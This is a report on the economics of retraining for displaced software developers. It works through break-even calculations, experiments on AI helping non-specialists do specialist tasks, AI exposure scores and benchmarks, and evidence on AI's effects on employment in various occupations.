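A developer can work out roughly what a long course would have to earn her. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nursing course takes two years including science prerequisites, costs $40,000 in fees and leaves no time for paid work. Her starting salary as a nurse would be $80,000. The time she needs to recover the cost depends on what she could earn if she did not enrol:

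Years to break even after qualifying = (2A + F) ÷ (N − A)

Here A is her annual pay without the course, F is the fees and N is her pay as a nurse.

| Best job without the course | Fees and lost pay | Extra pay each year as a nurse | Years to break even after qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary office work, $50,000 | $140,000 | $30,000 | 4.7 |
| Technical support, $60,000 | $160,000 | $20,000 | 8 |
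| Software testing at a small firm, $70,000 | $180,000 | $10,000 | 18 |
| Developer at a hospital, $110,000 | $260,000 | −$30,000 | Never |

The course makes financial sense only if her prospects in computing are poor. A small change in those prospects has a large effect on whether it is worthwhile, because higher pay in computing both raises the cost of studying and reduces the gain from nursing. If she expected to spend a year unemployed before finding the $60,000 support job, the course would cost her $100,000 and she would break even in five years.

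The 8-year payback in the table is calculated as if she is certain to finish. If there is a one-in-four chance that she drops out after the first year and takes the support job, having lost $80,000 in pay and fees, the average cost is $140,000 and the average gain is $15,000 a year, so the payback takes a little over 9 years. The calculation also gives a dollar in ten years the same value as a dollar now. At an interest rate of 3%, and with no risk of dropping out, the payback takes about 9.5 years.

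Public support would help her break even soonest if it replaced some of her lost pay as well as covering her fees. About 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, according to Jacobs and Canedy. The average voucher is therefore worth $2,500, which would shorten the eight years she needs to break even by about six weeks. A grant that paid all her fees would reduce the time to six years, and one that also covered half of her lost pay would reduce it to three.

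Her age also matters. *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) found that taking courses raised quarterly earnings by similar amounts for people over and under 35, although older workers were less likely to enrol. Jacobson and colleagues pointed out that the value of a course still differs, because older and younger workers have different numbers of working years left and give up different amounts of pay while they study. If the developer's alternative is the support job, she breaks even ten years after starting the course. Starting at 35 would then leave her perhaps 20 years to benefit, whereas if she started at 55 she would not break even until 65.

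## Experiments on whether AI lets outsiders do specialist work

A developer could avoid much of the cost of a long course if an AI system supplied the knowledge the course would have taught. To test this, researchers give people tasks from outside their occupation, let some of them use AI, and compare the results with specialists' work. They assign access to the AI at random, just as places were assigned in the training trials. But because the tasks take hours rather than months and nobody has to hire the participants, the experiments measure performance on a task rather than success in a new occupation.

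### Technologists writing investment articles

One experiment used software developers and data scientists as its outsiders. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) designed it in 2024 with IG Group, a British online trading firm whose web analysts write articles about investing for its website. *The GenAI Wall Effect* compared 12 of these analysts with 26 marketing specialists, who understood the analysts' work but had not written articles themselves, and 40 technology specialists, who had no background in marketing or writing.

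Participants planned an article, setting out its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tool, and IG executives graded the work from 1 to 5. The average grades in the table come from *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) and *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026).

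| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders planned about as well as the web analysts, and better than analysts who worked without it. The marketing specialists also wrote almost as well as the analysts. The technologists' articles scored about half a point, or 13%, lower.

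AI seems to have made no difference to how well the technologists wrote. Harvard Business Review reports that they scored 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it. Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI, so one of them may have swapped the figures, but the difference is tiny either way.

AI did save time, cutting the average across all participants from 63 minutes to 23 for planning and from 87 minutes to 22 for writing. If the technologists saved as much time as everyone else, they could produce an article of the same quality in less than a third of the time.

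### Knowledge distance

Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute these results to knowledge distance, meaning how far a person's expertise is from what the task requires. Planning an article follows a template, and a newcomer can usually tell whether a proposed outline is reasonable. Writing the article involves many small decisions about tone and emphasis, which people learn to make through experience.

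Candelon and Bojinov, who was one of the researchers, report in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (2026) that many technologists edited the tool's drafts as if they were technical documentation. They cut promotional language, made articles too short to do well in search engines, and removed lines that urged readers to act. One data scientist, unsure what the tool was doing, "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The marketing specialists knew what to keep and what to improve.

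Other technologists pasted in the tool's suggestions unchanged, according to Harvard Business Review. If the drafts were good and the technologists made them worse, they should have left the drafts alone, and a better tool would help them. If the drafts were mediocre and the marketing specialists improved them, technologists would have to learn some marketing to do as well. Grades for the unedited drafts would help show which case was more common.

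The groups were small. If half of the 12 web analysts had AI, their average grades with and without it each depend on about six people, and one unusually good writer could change either average noticeably. With so few analysts, only a large difference between their plans and the outsiders' would have been statistically significant, so the apparent tie is weak evidence that the groups planned equally well. The experiment also covered only one kind of article at one firm, with 2024 tools.

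The technologists worked for a trading firm and probably knew more about investing than most developers, which should have made the task easier. But they had no editor to correct them. A newly hired writer would have one and might improve within weeks.

### Commercial and technical staff at Procter & Gamble

AI did more to narrow the differences between specialists at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied 791 of its staff at one-day online workshops from May to July 2024. About half worked in research and development and the rest in commercial jobs. They proposed a new product, package or sales approach for their own part of the business, either alone or in pairs with one person from each specialism. The researchers randomly gave some individuals and some pairs a tool based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading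 model. Evaluators scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

| Who prepared the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI therefore did at least as well as a pair without it. Researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones when they worked without AI, but the two groups' ideas were about equally technical when they used it.

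Technical proposals scored no better or worse than commercial ones, so a more balanced set of ideas is not evidence that AI gave either group the other's expertise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also report that AI brought people who seldom worked on new products up to the standard of pairs with an experienced member. But when people worked alone without AI, the average scores of experienced and inexperienced staff were within 0.02 standard deviations of each other, so there was hardly any individual skill gap on this task for AI to close.

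The results are compatible with those from IG, because producing a proposal resembles planning an article more than writing one. AI did not make the proposals noticeably more feasible, and nobody had to develop a product. Participants also had to choose the best of their five initial ideas. About half of the pairs without AI chose correctly, compared with roughly 37% of the individuals and pairs who used it. The AI users still ended up with better ideas on average, because their initial ideas were all better.

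The participants had been with the company for more than ten years on average and were working on problems from their own business units. Unlike a developer joining from a software firm, they already knew the customers, the products and how the company usually developed them.

### Consultants doing data science

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, tested a move in the opposite direction, from general business work into technical work. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gave its consultants three data-science tasks in March and April 2024:

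- writing Python code to clean and combine two sets of sales data
- finding errors in a statistical analysis and interpreting its results
- building a model to predict football matches

The consultants had 90 minutes for each of two tasks. A random half had ChatGPT and a short lesson in using it, while the others learned to use search engines and programming websites. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could guide people but would get the answer wrong on its own. They compared the consultants' scores with those of 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI.

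| Task | Points below data scientists, without ChatGPT | Points below data scientists, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 |

On the coding task, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. BCG reports that even consultants using ChatGPT who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' score.

However, most of the consultants had cleaned data with other software, so they were not complete outsiders and knew what a correct result should look like. In this respect they were more like IG's marketing specialists than its technologists. The benchmark was also easier to approach than it would be in a real job market, where an employer could give ChatGPT to its data scientists too. IG's experiment allowed for this by giving AI to both the outsiders and the insiders it compared.

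Only 487 of the nearly 1,000 consultants who signed up finished both tasks. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, so this probably did not bias the comparison, but those who stayed may have been unusually interested in technical work. Several of the researchers worked for BCG or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

One result is encouraging for technology workers. Among the ChatGPT users, consultants with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 points higher than novices on all three tasks, including the statistics task, which required no code. BCG suggests that programming teaches people to break a problem into parts that they can check. But people who can program may also know more statistics. IG's developers presumably had the same habit, but it did not help them write marketing articles, perhaps because an article can't be tested for errors the way code can.

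### Whether the gains last

Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton because it extends what people can do only while they are using it. After the tasks, they asked every consultant five questions about coding, probability and machine learning, and told them not to use ChatGPT. Those who had used it for the tasks did no better than those who had not.

This result alone does not show that ChatGPT users learned nothing, since the other consultants had been practising too. But according to BCG, people who had done the coding task did no better on the coding question than people who had not, so there is little sign that anyone learned much. The test was also demanding, because the consultants had spent no more than 90 minutes on each subject and nobody had told them to expect questions afterwards. People who used AI every day for a year, and wanted to learn, might retain far more. Dell'Acqua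 and colleagues also leave open whether AI helps people build up knowledge or only gives them temporary access to it.

A developer who always has the tool at work may not need to remember what it tells her. She still has to notice its mistakes, and using it may not teach her to do that. The BCG researchers asked consultants how likely ChatGPT was to solve various problems. On four that it could not solve, consultants who had just used it rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than consultants who had not. Those who were overconfident about ChatGPT at the start still gained a lot from it, though slightly less than the rest.

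In the Procter & Gamble experiment, participants who used AI were about nine percentage points less likely than those who didn't to expect their proposal to be in the top tenth, although their proposals were better on average. People can therefore underestimate AI-assisted work as well as overestimate it.

### Newer tools

All three experiments used AI from 2024, which could draft text and code but needed a person to direct each step, unlike today's agents. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit they found at IG to move as the tools improve.

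Better tools would not necessarily help someone change occupation. If an AI system could write an article that needed no editing, a technologist who used it would match the web analysts, but IG would have little reason to employ either to write. An outsider benefits most from a tool that can fill the gaps in her knowledge but cannot do the job without her. The consultants had such a tool in 2024, because the researchers had chosen tasks that ChatGPT could not finish alone. Current systems could probably do at least the data cleaning without them.

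Experiments with newer tools also need suitable participants. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment in which university students had to learn and apply unfamiliar technical material under time pressure. The paper treats them as a reasonable substitute for employees who are new to a role or changing roles. But most students have no earlier profession, so an experiment on them could miss a problem seen at IG, where some of the technologists' mistakes came from applying their own profession's standards to another profession.

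### A shorter route into a new field

Optimists can conclude from these results that AI will shorten retraining but not replace it. Olga Pirog, who used to run data and AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that AI speeds up learning only for people who already understand the basics of a field. She thought companies should spend less time making novices practise writing and more time teaching them what makes writing good. A developer who followed this advice would learn to recognise good work in her new field and leave more of the production to AI.

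The researchers involved draw different conclusions about how far a technology worker could move from their field. Candelon and Bojinov write that a software developer probably could not move into content creation without substantial retraining. Rand, summarising the same experiment, concludes that a data scientist could become a marketing or financial analyst within the same company with significantly less retraining. Both may be right, since an analyst's work is closer to data science than an article writer's is. But the experiment did not retrain anyone, so it could not measure how much retraining time AI would save. It also sorted people by occupation without measuring the distance between occupations numerically, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether a particular job is close enough to move into.

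The results suggest that AI would help people more with changing sector than with changing occupation. A developer who moves to a hospital can check whether her code runs, and an AI system can explain what a medication order contains. Its explanations are less likely to cover the undocumented rules she would normally learn from colleagues. If she retrains as a nurse, AI can help her study for the examination but cannot replace the clinical placements or the licence.

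Faster learning helps people change occupation only if employers hire beginners. Pirog warned that companies that employ only experts to edit AI's work will stop training the next generation of experts. People who change occupation usually start in junior jobs, so they would lose this route too.

### The case for training domain experts

Pessimists draw the opposite lesson, that employers should teach their existing specialists to use AI instead of hiring technologists and teaching them the field. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, make this argument about AI agents, saying that "domain expertise is the scarce input", while people can learn to use AI tools. For example, an agent that drafts contracts will sometimes invent a clause, which a former paralegal who knows contract law can catch but a programmer without legal training probably cannot. They therefore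 advise against retraining displaced office workers as software engineers and favour programmes that build on what people already know.

The experiments offer some support for this view. With ChatGPT, BCG's consultants came close to data scientists at coding, while IG's technologists wrote no better with AI than without it. If this pattern held more widely, AI would make it easier for specialists in other fields to do technical work than for technologists to do the specialists' work. An insurer's analysts, for example, could write more of their own code, and the insurer would need fewer programmers. However, two experiments with different tasks, tools and scoring cannot establish this pattern, and the consultants had relevant experience that the technologists lacked.

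Gupta and Kumar scored 236 occupations in finance, law, health care, sales and administration without running an experiment themselves. They based the scores on task descriptions and assumptions about how fast employers would adopt AI agents. They also identified 17 kinds of new job from job advertisements and their own observations of companies using agents. Some involve checking agents' work in law or finance. Others, such as monitoring agents and diagnosing their failures, might suit a displaced systems administrator, although Gupta and Kumar say the new jobs do not generally require programming.

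Gupta and Kumar's figures suggest that many domain experts would lose their jobs too. In one example, a single human reviewer corrects the mistakes of fifty AI bookkeeping agents. In their middle scenario for the San Francisco Bay Area, agents eliminate 116,000 jobs and create 58,000 to 93,000 new ones. Both figures depend heavily on assumptions, including that new jobs replace 50% to 80% of those lost, a range they consider plausible based on earlier waves of automation. If the figures are roughly right, a technologist looking for one of the new jobs would compete with thousands of displaced specialists who already know the field.

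### What automation does to pay

Even if AI makes a field easier to enter, newcomers may earn less than they expected. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on an occupation's pay depends on which tasks it removes. Suppose an accountant divides her week between typing in receipts and deciding how to treat unusual transactions. If software takes over the typing, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so fewer people can do it and pay rises. If software takes over the difficult decisions instead, more people can do the remaining work, and competition among them lowers pay.

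Lecture slides from MIT (2026) set out the expected effects for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks.

| Tasks that automation removes | Average expertise the job requires | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks | Falls | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Routine tasks that need little expertise | Rises | Flat or falls | Rises |

Workers in both cases produce more per hour. Higher productivity is therefore not enough to tell them whether automation will raise their pay.

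Autor and Thompson tested the theory on about four decades of American data by comparing the expertise needed for the tasks that each occupation had lost and gained (summarized in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *Expertise* reports that, as predicted, wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed tasks that needed little expertise. The opposite happened where it had removed expert tasks. The kind of task mattered separately from the number of tasks.

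*Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) applies the argument to AI. But the historical data mostly reflect earlier technologies, which were better at routine work than at expert judgement. If an AI system can do nearly all of an occupation's tasks, little work may be left for newcomers, and employment could fall even though the remaining tasks are easy.

For a displaced developer, the theory implies that the fields that become easier to enter will tend to be those with downward pressure on pay. The experiments illustrate both harder and easier entry. At IG, AI removed the differences between groups in planning, which seems to require less expertise than writing, so the remaining job would be harder for an outsider to enter. At BCG, AI helped consultants write code, which had been expert work. If the same effects occurred on a large scale, developers' old occupation could pay less while some of the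 alternatives became harder to enter.

A variation on the invented nursing example shows how much a fall in pay could matter. Suppose a developer turns down a $60,000 support job to take a two-year course that has the same $40,000 in fees and leads to an $80,000 job needing no licence. The course would cost her $160,000 in fees and lost pay, and she would break even eight years after qualifying. If AI halved both the length of the course and the fees, it would cost her $80,000 and she would break even in four years. But if the easier entry also reduced pay in the new job to $70,000, she would gain only $10,000 a year and would again need eight years.

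## How far AI has spread to work outside technology

The payback on retraining also depends on whether the new job will still exist when the developer qualifies. To judge that, she needs to know what AI can do in the field (capability), how much people there use it (adoption), and whether employers need fewer workers as a result. These are separate questions, though news reports often treat them as one. An AI system that can draft contracts doesn't affect paralegals until law firms use it, and a firm that uses it may take on more clients instead of cutting staff.

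### How an exposure score works

Most scores of AI exposure derive from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2024. They took O*NET's lists of the tasks in each occupation and asked human raters and GPT-4 whether access to a language model would let a worker finish each task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality.

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) use the answers to score each task. A task gets 1 if a general-purpose AI system is enough to save that much time, and 0 if AI would not save it. It gets 0.5 if the saving would require extra software, such as a link to the employer's records, or an ability to interpret images. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes. The table uses invented figures for a paralegal.

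| Task | Share of time | What AI would need | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and summaries | 40% | A general-purpose system | 1 |
| Updating the firm's case files | 40% | Extra software | 0.5 |
| Meeting clients and attending court | 20% | AI would not save enough time | 0 |

Exposure = (0.4 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.6

A score of 0.6 does not mean that AI will do 60% of the paralegal's job. Counting tasks that need extra software as half is a convention. The paralegal would score 0.4 if those tasks counted for nothing and 0.8 if they counted in full. Researchers often describe workers as exposed when their occupation scores above 0.5, so the weight affects how many workers count as exposed. On the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million American workers are above that line if extra-software tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million if they count for half and 74.1 million if they count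 in full.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet. They had seven newer models rate the tasks again, assuming that workers have an AI agent that can browse the web and use office programs. When tasks that need extra software counted for half a point, one version of their index counted 30.1 million exposed workers, fewer than under the old ratings. When those tasks counted for nothing, it counted 8.6 million, more than the old ratings gave on the same basis. The newer models rated more tasks as ones AI could speed up directly and far fewer as ones it could speed up only with extra software.

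### Why the rankings differ

*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares scores from several teams that measured how exposed jobs are to different technologies. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers in general could take over, Webb matched job tasks to the text of AI patents, and Felten and colleagues linked progress in AI to the abilities that jobs require.

| Score | Three of its five most exposed occupations | Correlation with wages |
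|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Data entry keyers, insurance underwriters, tax preparers | −0.56 |
| Webb | Marine engineers, water-treatment operators, astronomers | +0.27 |
| Felten and colleagues | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners, actuaries | +0.54 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Survey researchers, interpreters, public relations specialists | +0.42 |

Actuarial work is one of the easier professions for a mathematically trained developer to enter. It is near the top of one list but not in the top five of the others.

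Scores also depend on which language model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yin and colleagues repeated Eloundou's procedure with three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. Scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine thinking with physical work. It is hard to tell which model was right because the usual procedure does not show how a model reached its score, as *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, an AI system can add up the prices in a restaurant order, but the score depends on an unstated estimate of how much of the waiter's task that is.

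The three models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) gave much closer averages, between 29 and 33. The paper estimates how readily AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Its scores correlate with Eloundou's at about 0.92, but the correlation falls to around 0.4 when tasks that AI cannot do for physical reasons are left out. The two measures therefore agree that AI can't do physical work such as roofing, but they agree much less about which desk jobs are most exposed, and a developer would mostly be choosing among desk jobs.

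Some researchers count how often people use AI for each occupation's tasks instead of rating what AI could do. These counts depend on who uses the product. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared each occupation's share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to its official projected employment growth through 2034. In conversations from December 2024, occupations with more use had better projected growth, though the link was weak enough to be due to chance. In conversations from February 2026, occupations with more use had clearly worse projected growth. The paper used the same projections both times, so the reversal came from a change in the mix of conversations.

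Lund and colleagues also describe work by Frank and colleagues, who found that no single score predicted unemployment well. A weighted combination of several scores explained about 30% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. An occupation's average score may also misstate a newcomer's exposure, since *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that exposure differs between junior and senior posts in the same occupation. A developer comparing two careers can therefore reasonably ignore a small gap between their scores.

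### Exposure in fields close to software

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) compared O*NET's skill ratings with Anthropic's AI exposure figures for 744 occupations. Exposure tended to be higher in jobs where programming is more important (a correlation of +0.46), and also where reading or writing is (+0.37 for each). It tended to be lower in jobs where troubleshooting is more important (−0.40) or where running equipment is, which O*NET calls "operation and control" (−0.46).

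These correlations are moderate. A correlation of 0.46 means that the importance of programming accounts for about a fifth (0.21) of the variation in exposure. Part of this relationship comes from computing jobs, since computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 0.75. Anthropic's figures also measure use of Claude, which is popular with programmers, so they are closer to a measure of adoption than of capability.

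Capability ratings, however, show a similar pattern. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had three language models rate 99,157 small pieces of work against four stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded chatbots to today's agents. On a 100-point scale, exposure rose by 57 points for software developers, 59 for database administrators and 58 for technical writers, compared with about 10 for roofers and drywall installers.

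Jobs that use most of a developer's skills therefore tend to be exposed to AI, while less exposed jobs usually require physical skill, a licence or both. The adaptive capacity index largely does not account for this problem.

### Tests on professional tasks

Exposure scores are opinions about what AI could do. OpenAI's GDPval instead tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, financial analysts, customer-service representatives and nurses. Experts from the same occupation compare an AI system's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. According to *GDPval Benchmark Design*, a summary of the test, experts in the first results rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's about half the time.

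Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks them on its own version of the test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, closely followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts how often one competitor will beat another. The scale sets another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. On the usual formula, a lead of 266 points means that evaluators would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 82% of the time:

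1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−266/400)) = 0.82

The rating compares AI systems with each other, so it does not show how often they now match a professional.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test that uses whole freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the test came out in 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a sixfold rise, but the AI's work still fell short on more than five projects in six. More capable models have come out since.

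The gap between the two tests suggests that AI is better at a well-defined piece of work than at a whole job. Both tests leave out physical work. A nurse's task in GDPval is to produce a document, so a good result does not show that AI could look after a patient.

### Five possible destinations

**Customer service** is easy to enter and among the fields most exposed to AI. Representatives score 0.70 on Anthropic's measure of exposure, second only to programmers. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists have found weaker employment in customer service, marketing and graphic design.

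**Finance** already employs many technology workers. Mouchel and colleagues' index puts business and financial occupations at 0.55, slightly above the 2023 ratings, although it lowered the ratings of almost every other group. Jadhav and Danve quote JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as saying in February 2026 that AI had displaced some of the bank's staff and that the bank offered them other jobs. That is reassuring for the bank's employees but less so for outsiders, who have to compete with them for vacancies.

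**Law** is the other group whose exposure rose, from 0.49 to 0.60, and exposure for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which law students with GPT-4 finished drafting tasks 22% faster on average. Lawyers must hold a licence and can answer to a court for their work. Paralegals usually need no licence, so paralegal work is the legal job a developer could enter soonest, but it is also one of the most exposed.

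Nursing looks safer on these measures, partly because of how the newer ones classify tasks. Mouchel and colleagues had their models label each task by the step that takes most of the time. If examining a child takes longer than writing up the notes, the task no longer counts as exposed just because AI can write the notes. The score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, and health-care practitioners had one of the largest falls of any group. But medical records specialists score 0.67 on Anthropic's measure, so a developer who joins a hospital to manage its data may be in a more exposed job than the nurses there.

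**Electrical work** involves wiring buildings and finding faults, which no chatbot can do alone. AI has also raised demand for construction workers. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that the kinds of construction linked to data centres employ 319,000 more people than they would if their employment had followed the wider construction trend since 2022. Many of these jobs will end when the buildings are complete, and an electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, so someone who starts now may qualify after the data-centre boom is over.

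### How many employers and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any part of their work during the previous two weeks. Its figures for autumn 2026 vary considerably by industry and business size.

| Businesses | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| All | 25.0% |
| Computing and publishing | More than 60% |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% |
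| At least 250 employees | 40.7% |

Lichtenberg gives the overall figure and the one for computing and publishing. The health-care figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied, and the figure for large firms comes from Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use in November 2025, which raised the measured rate, so older figures are not comparable. Under the new question, the health-care rate still rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in under a year. A clinic counts as a user if its office staff draft letters with AI, even if its nurses never use it.

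Other surveys give much higher numbers. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firms used AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September. The Census figure is lower partly because it counts all firms equally, whatever their size. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, about 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

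Many individual workers use AI only lightly. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Even the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. In a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of firms reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and the rest no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey also reported no effect. The executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase. Executives decide on hiring, but managers have often been wrong about new technology.

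### Employment in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford University, who use payroll records from ADP. In August 2026 they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below its expected level (mentioned in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). They did not find widespread displacement. In the 2025 version of their study, older workers' employment had changed by similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations.

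Dominski and colleagues found a similar split by age when they compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 in the government's monthly household survey. For every 12-point rise in an occupation's exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% relative to occupations with similar staff. Total employment fell by about 2%, too little to distinguish from chance. People under 30 hold about a quarter of these jobs, so an 8% fall among them would by itself lower total employment by about 2%.

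Most of the decline was in office and customer-service jobs and among young people without degrees. Technical occupations contributed little. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer beginners but laid off few of those they had. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

Many displaced developers are graduates in that age range, so this result is encouraging. But the people who gained may already have had experience in the occupation. A 40-year-old who has just retrained as a financial analyst matches that group in age and education but is as inexperienced as the group that lost. The published results do not separate the effects of age, education and experience.

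Other researchers doubt that AI caused the decline at all. A review of the evidence by Brookings, a Washington research organisation, describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Rising interest rates fit that timing better than AI does. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less among exposed workers than among others. Dominski and colleagues found that remote work might account for up to half of the decline they had measured among young workers.

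Evidence from other countries is mixed too:

- In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment had not noticeably fallen.
- In Canada, a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.
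- In Denmark, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report, researchers could rule out effects larger than 1%.
- Across Europe, employment has grown faster in more exposed groups of occupations, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). That comparison uses only nine very broad groups, so it could miss losses in particular jobs.

The French and Canadian results conflict less than they seem to, because a general slowdown in hiring would reduce youth employment everywhere and AI could still make the fall larger in exposed jobs. Results also change as researchers revise their methods. In an earlier paper, summarised by Lund and colleagues, Dominski and Lee found that employment had fallen substantially in highly exposed occupations. When they used a new score and added another year of data, the overall decline was no longer clear.

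AI's effects on employment may be spreading. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, describes a memo from October in which Goldman Sachs found these effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services as well as technology.

### Why exposed fields may keep hiring

If AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy more of it. Suppose AI lets each paralegal handle 25% more cases, and law firms pass the whole saving on to clients, so that the price of a case falls by 20%. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price:

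Jobs afterwards ÷ jobs before = 1.25^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity | Change in cases | Change in paralegal jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% |
| 2 | +56% | +25% |

Demand for legal help might rise sharply if it became cheaper, since many people who need a lawyer can't afford one. A company is unlikely to want twice as many payroll records because they have become cheaper. Exposure scores don't measure demand, so of two occupations with the same score, one could grow while the other shrinks.

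Rules can also keep people in a job that AI could mostly do. Dominski and colleagues break down a tax preparer's work into steps such as gathering documents, calculating the tax and authorising the return. AI may do the calculation well, but the law can still require a person to take responsibility for the result. This protects assistants less than it protects the person who signs the return, and career changers usually start as assistants.

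AI may also create new kinds of work. Brookings cites research by Autor and colleagues on earlier technologies, which found that newly created occupations added to employment, especially when an innovation helped workers instead of replacing them. A score based on existing tasks cannot include any new jobs AI creates, and nobody knows yet how many there will be.

### Competition for safer jobs

A field that AI hardly affects may still be a poor destination if many other displaced workers move there too. Goldman Sachs has forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That would be roughly 15 million people in the United States, which has fewer than a million electricians. Goldman also found that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until recessions, so many of these people might be looking for work at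 the same time.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) models what happens when a technology lowers pay in an occupation. Some workers leave for other occupations, mostly ones that use similar skills. This limits the losses, because those who leave find better-paid work and those who stay face less competition. But if the technology also lowers pay in the similar occupations, workers gain little by moving to them, and few have the skills that unaffected occupations require.

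Fan placed occupations on a map of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, then asked the language model GPT-4o which of 19,200 tasks AI could carry out. The affected occupations were close together on the map, as were those affected by earlier automation. This clustering reduced workers' mobility by about a third. On average, workers recovered only around 20% of their wage losses by changing occupation.

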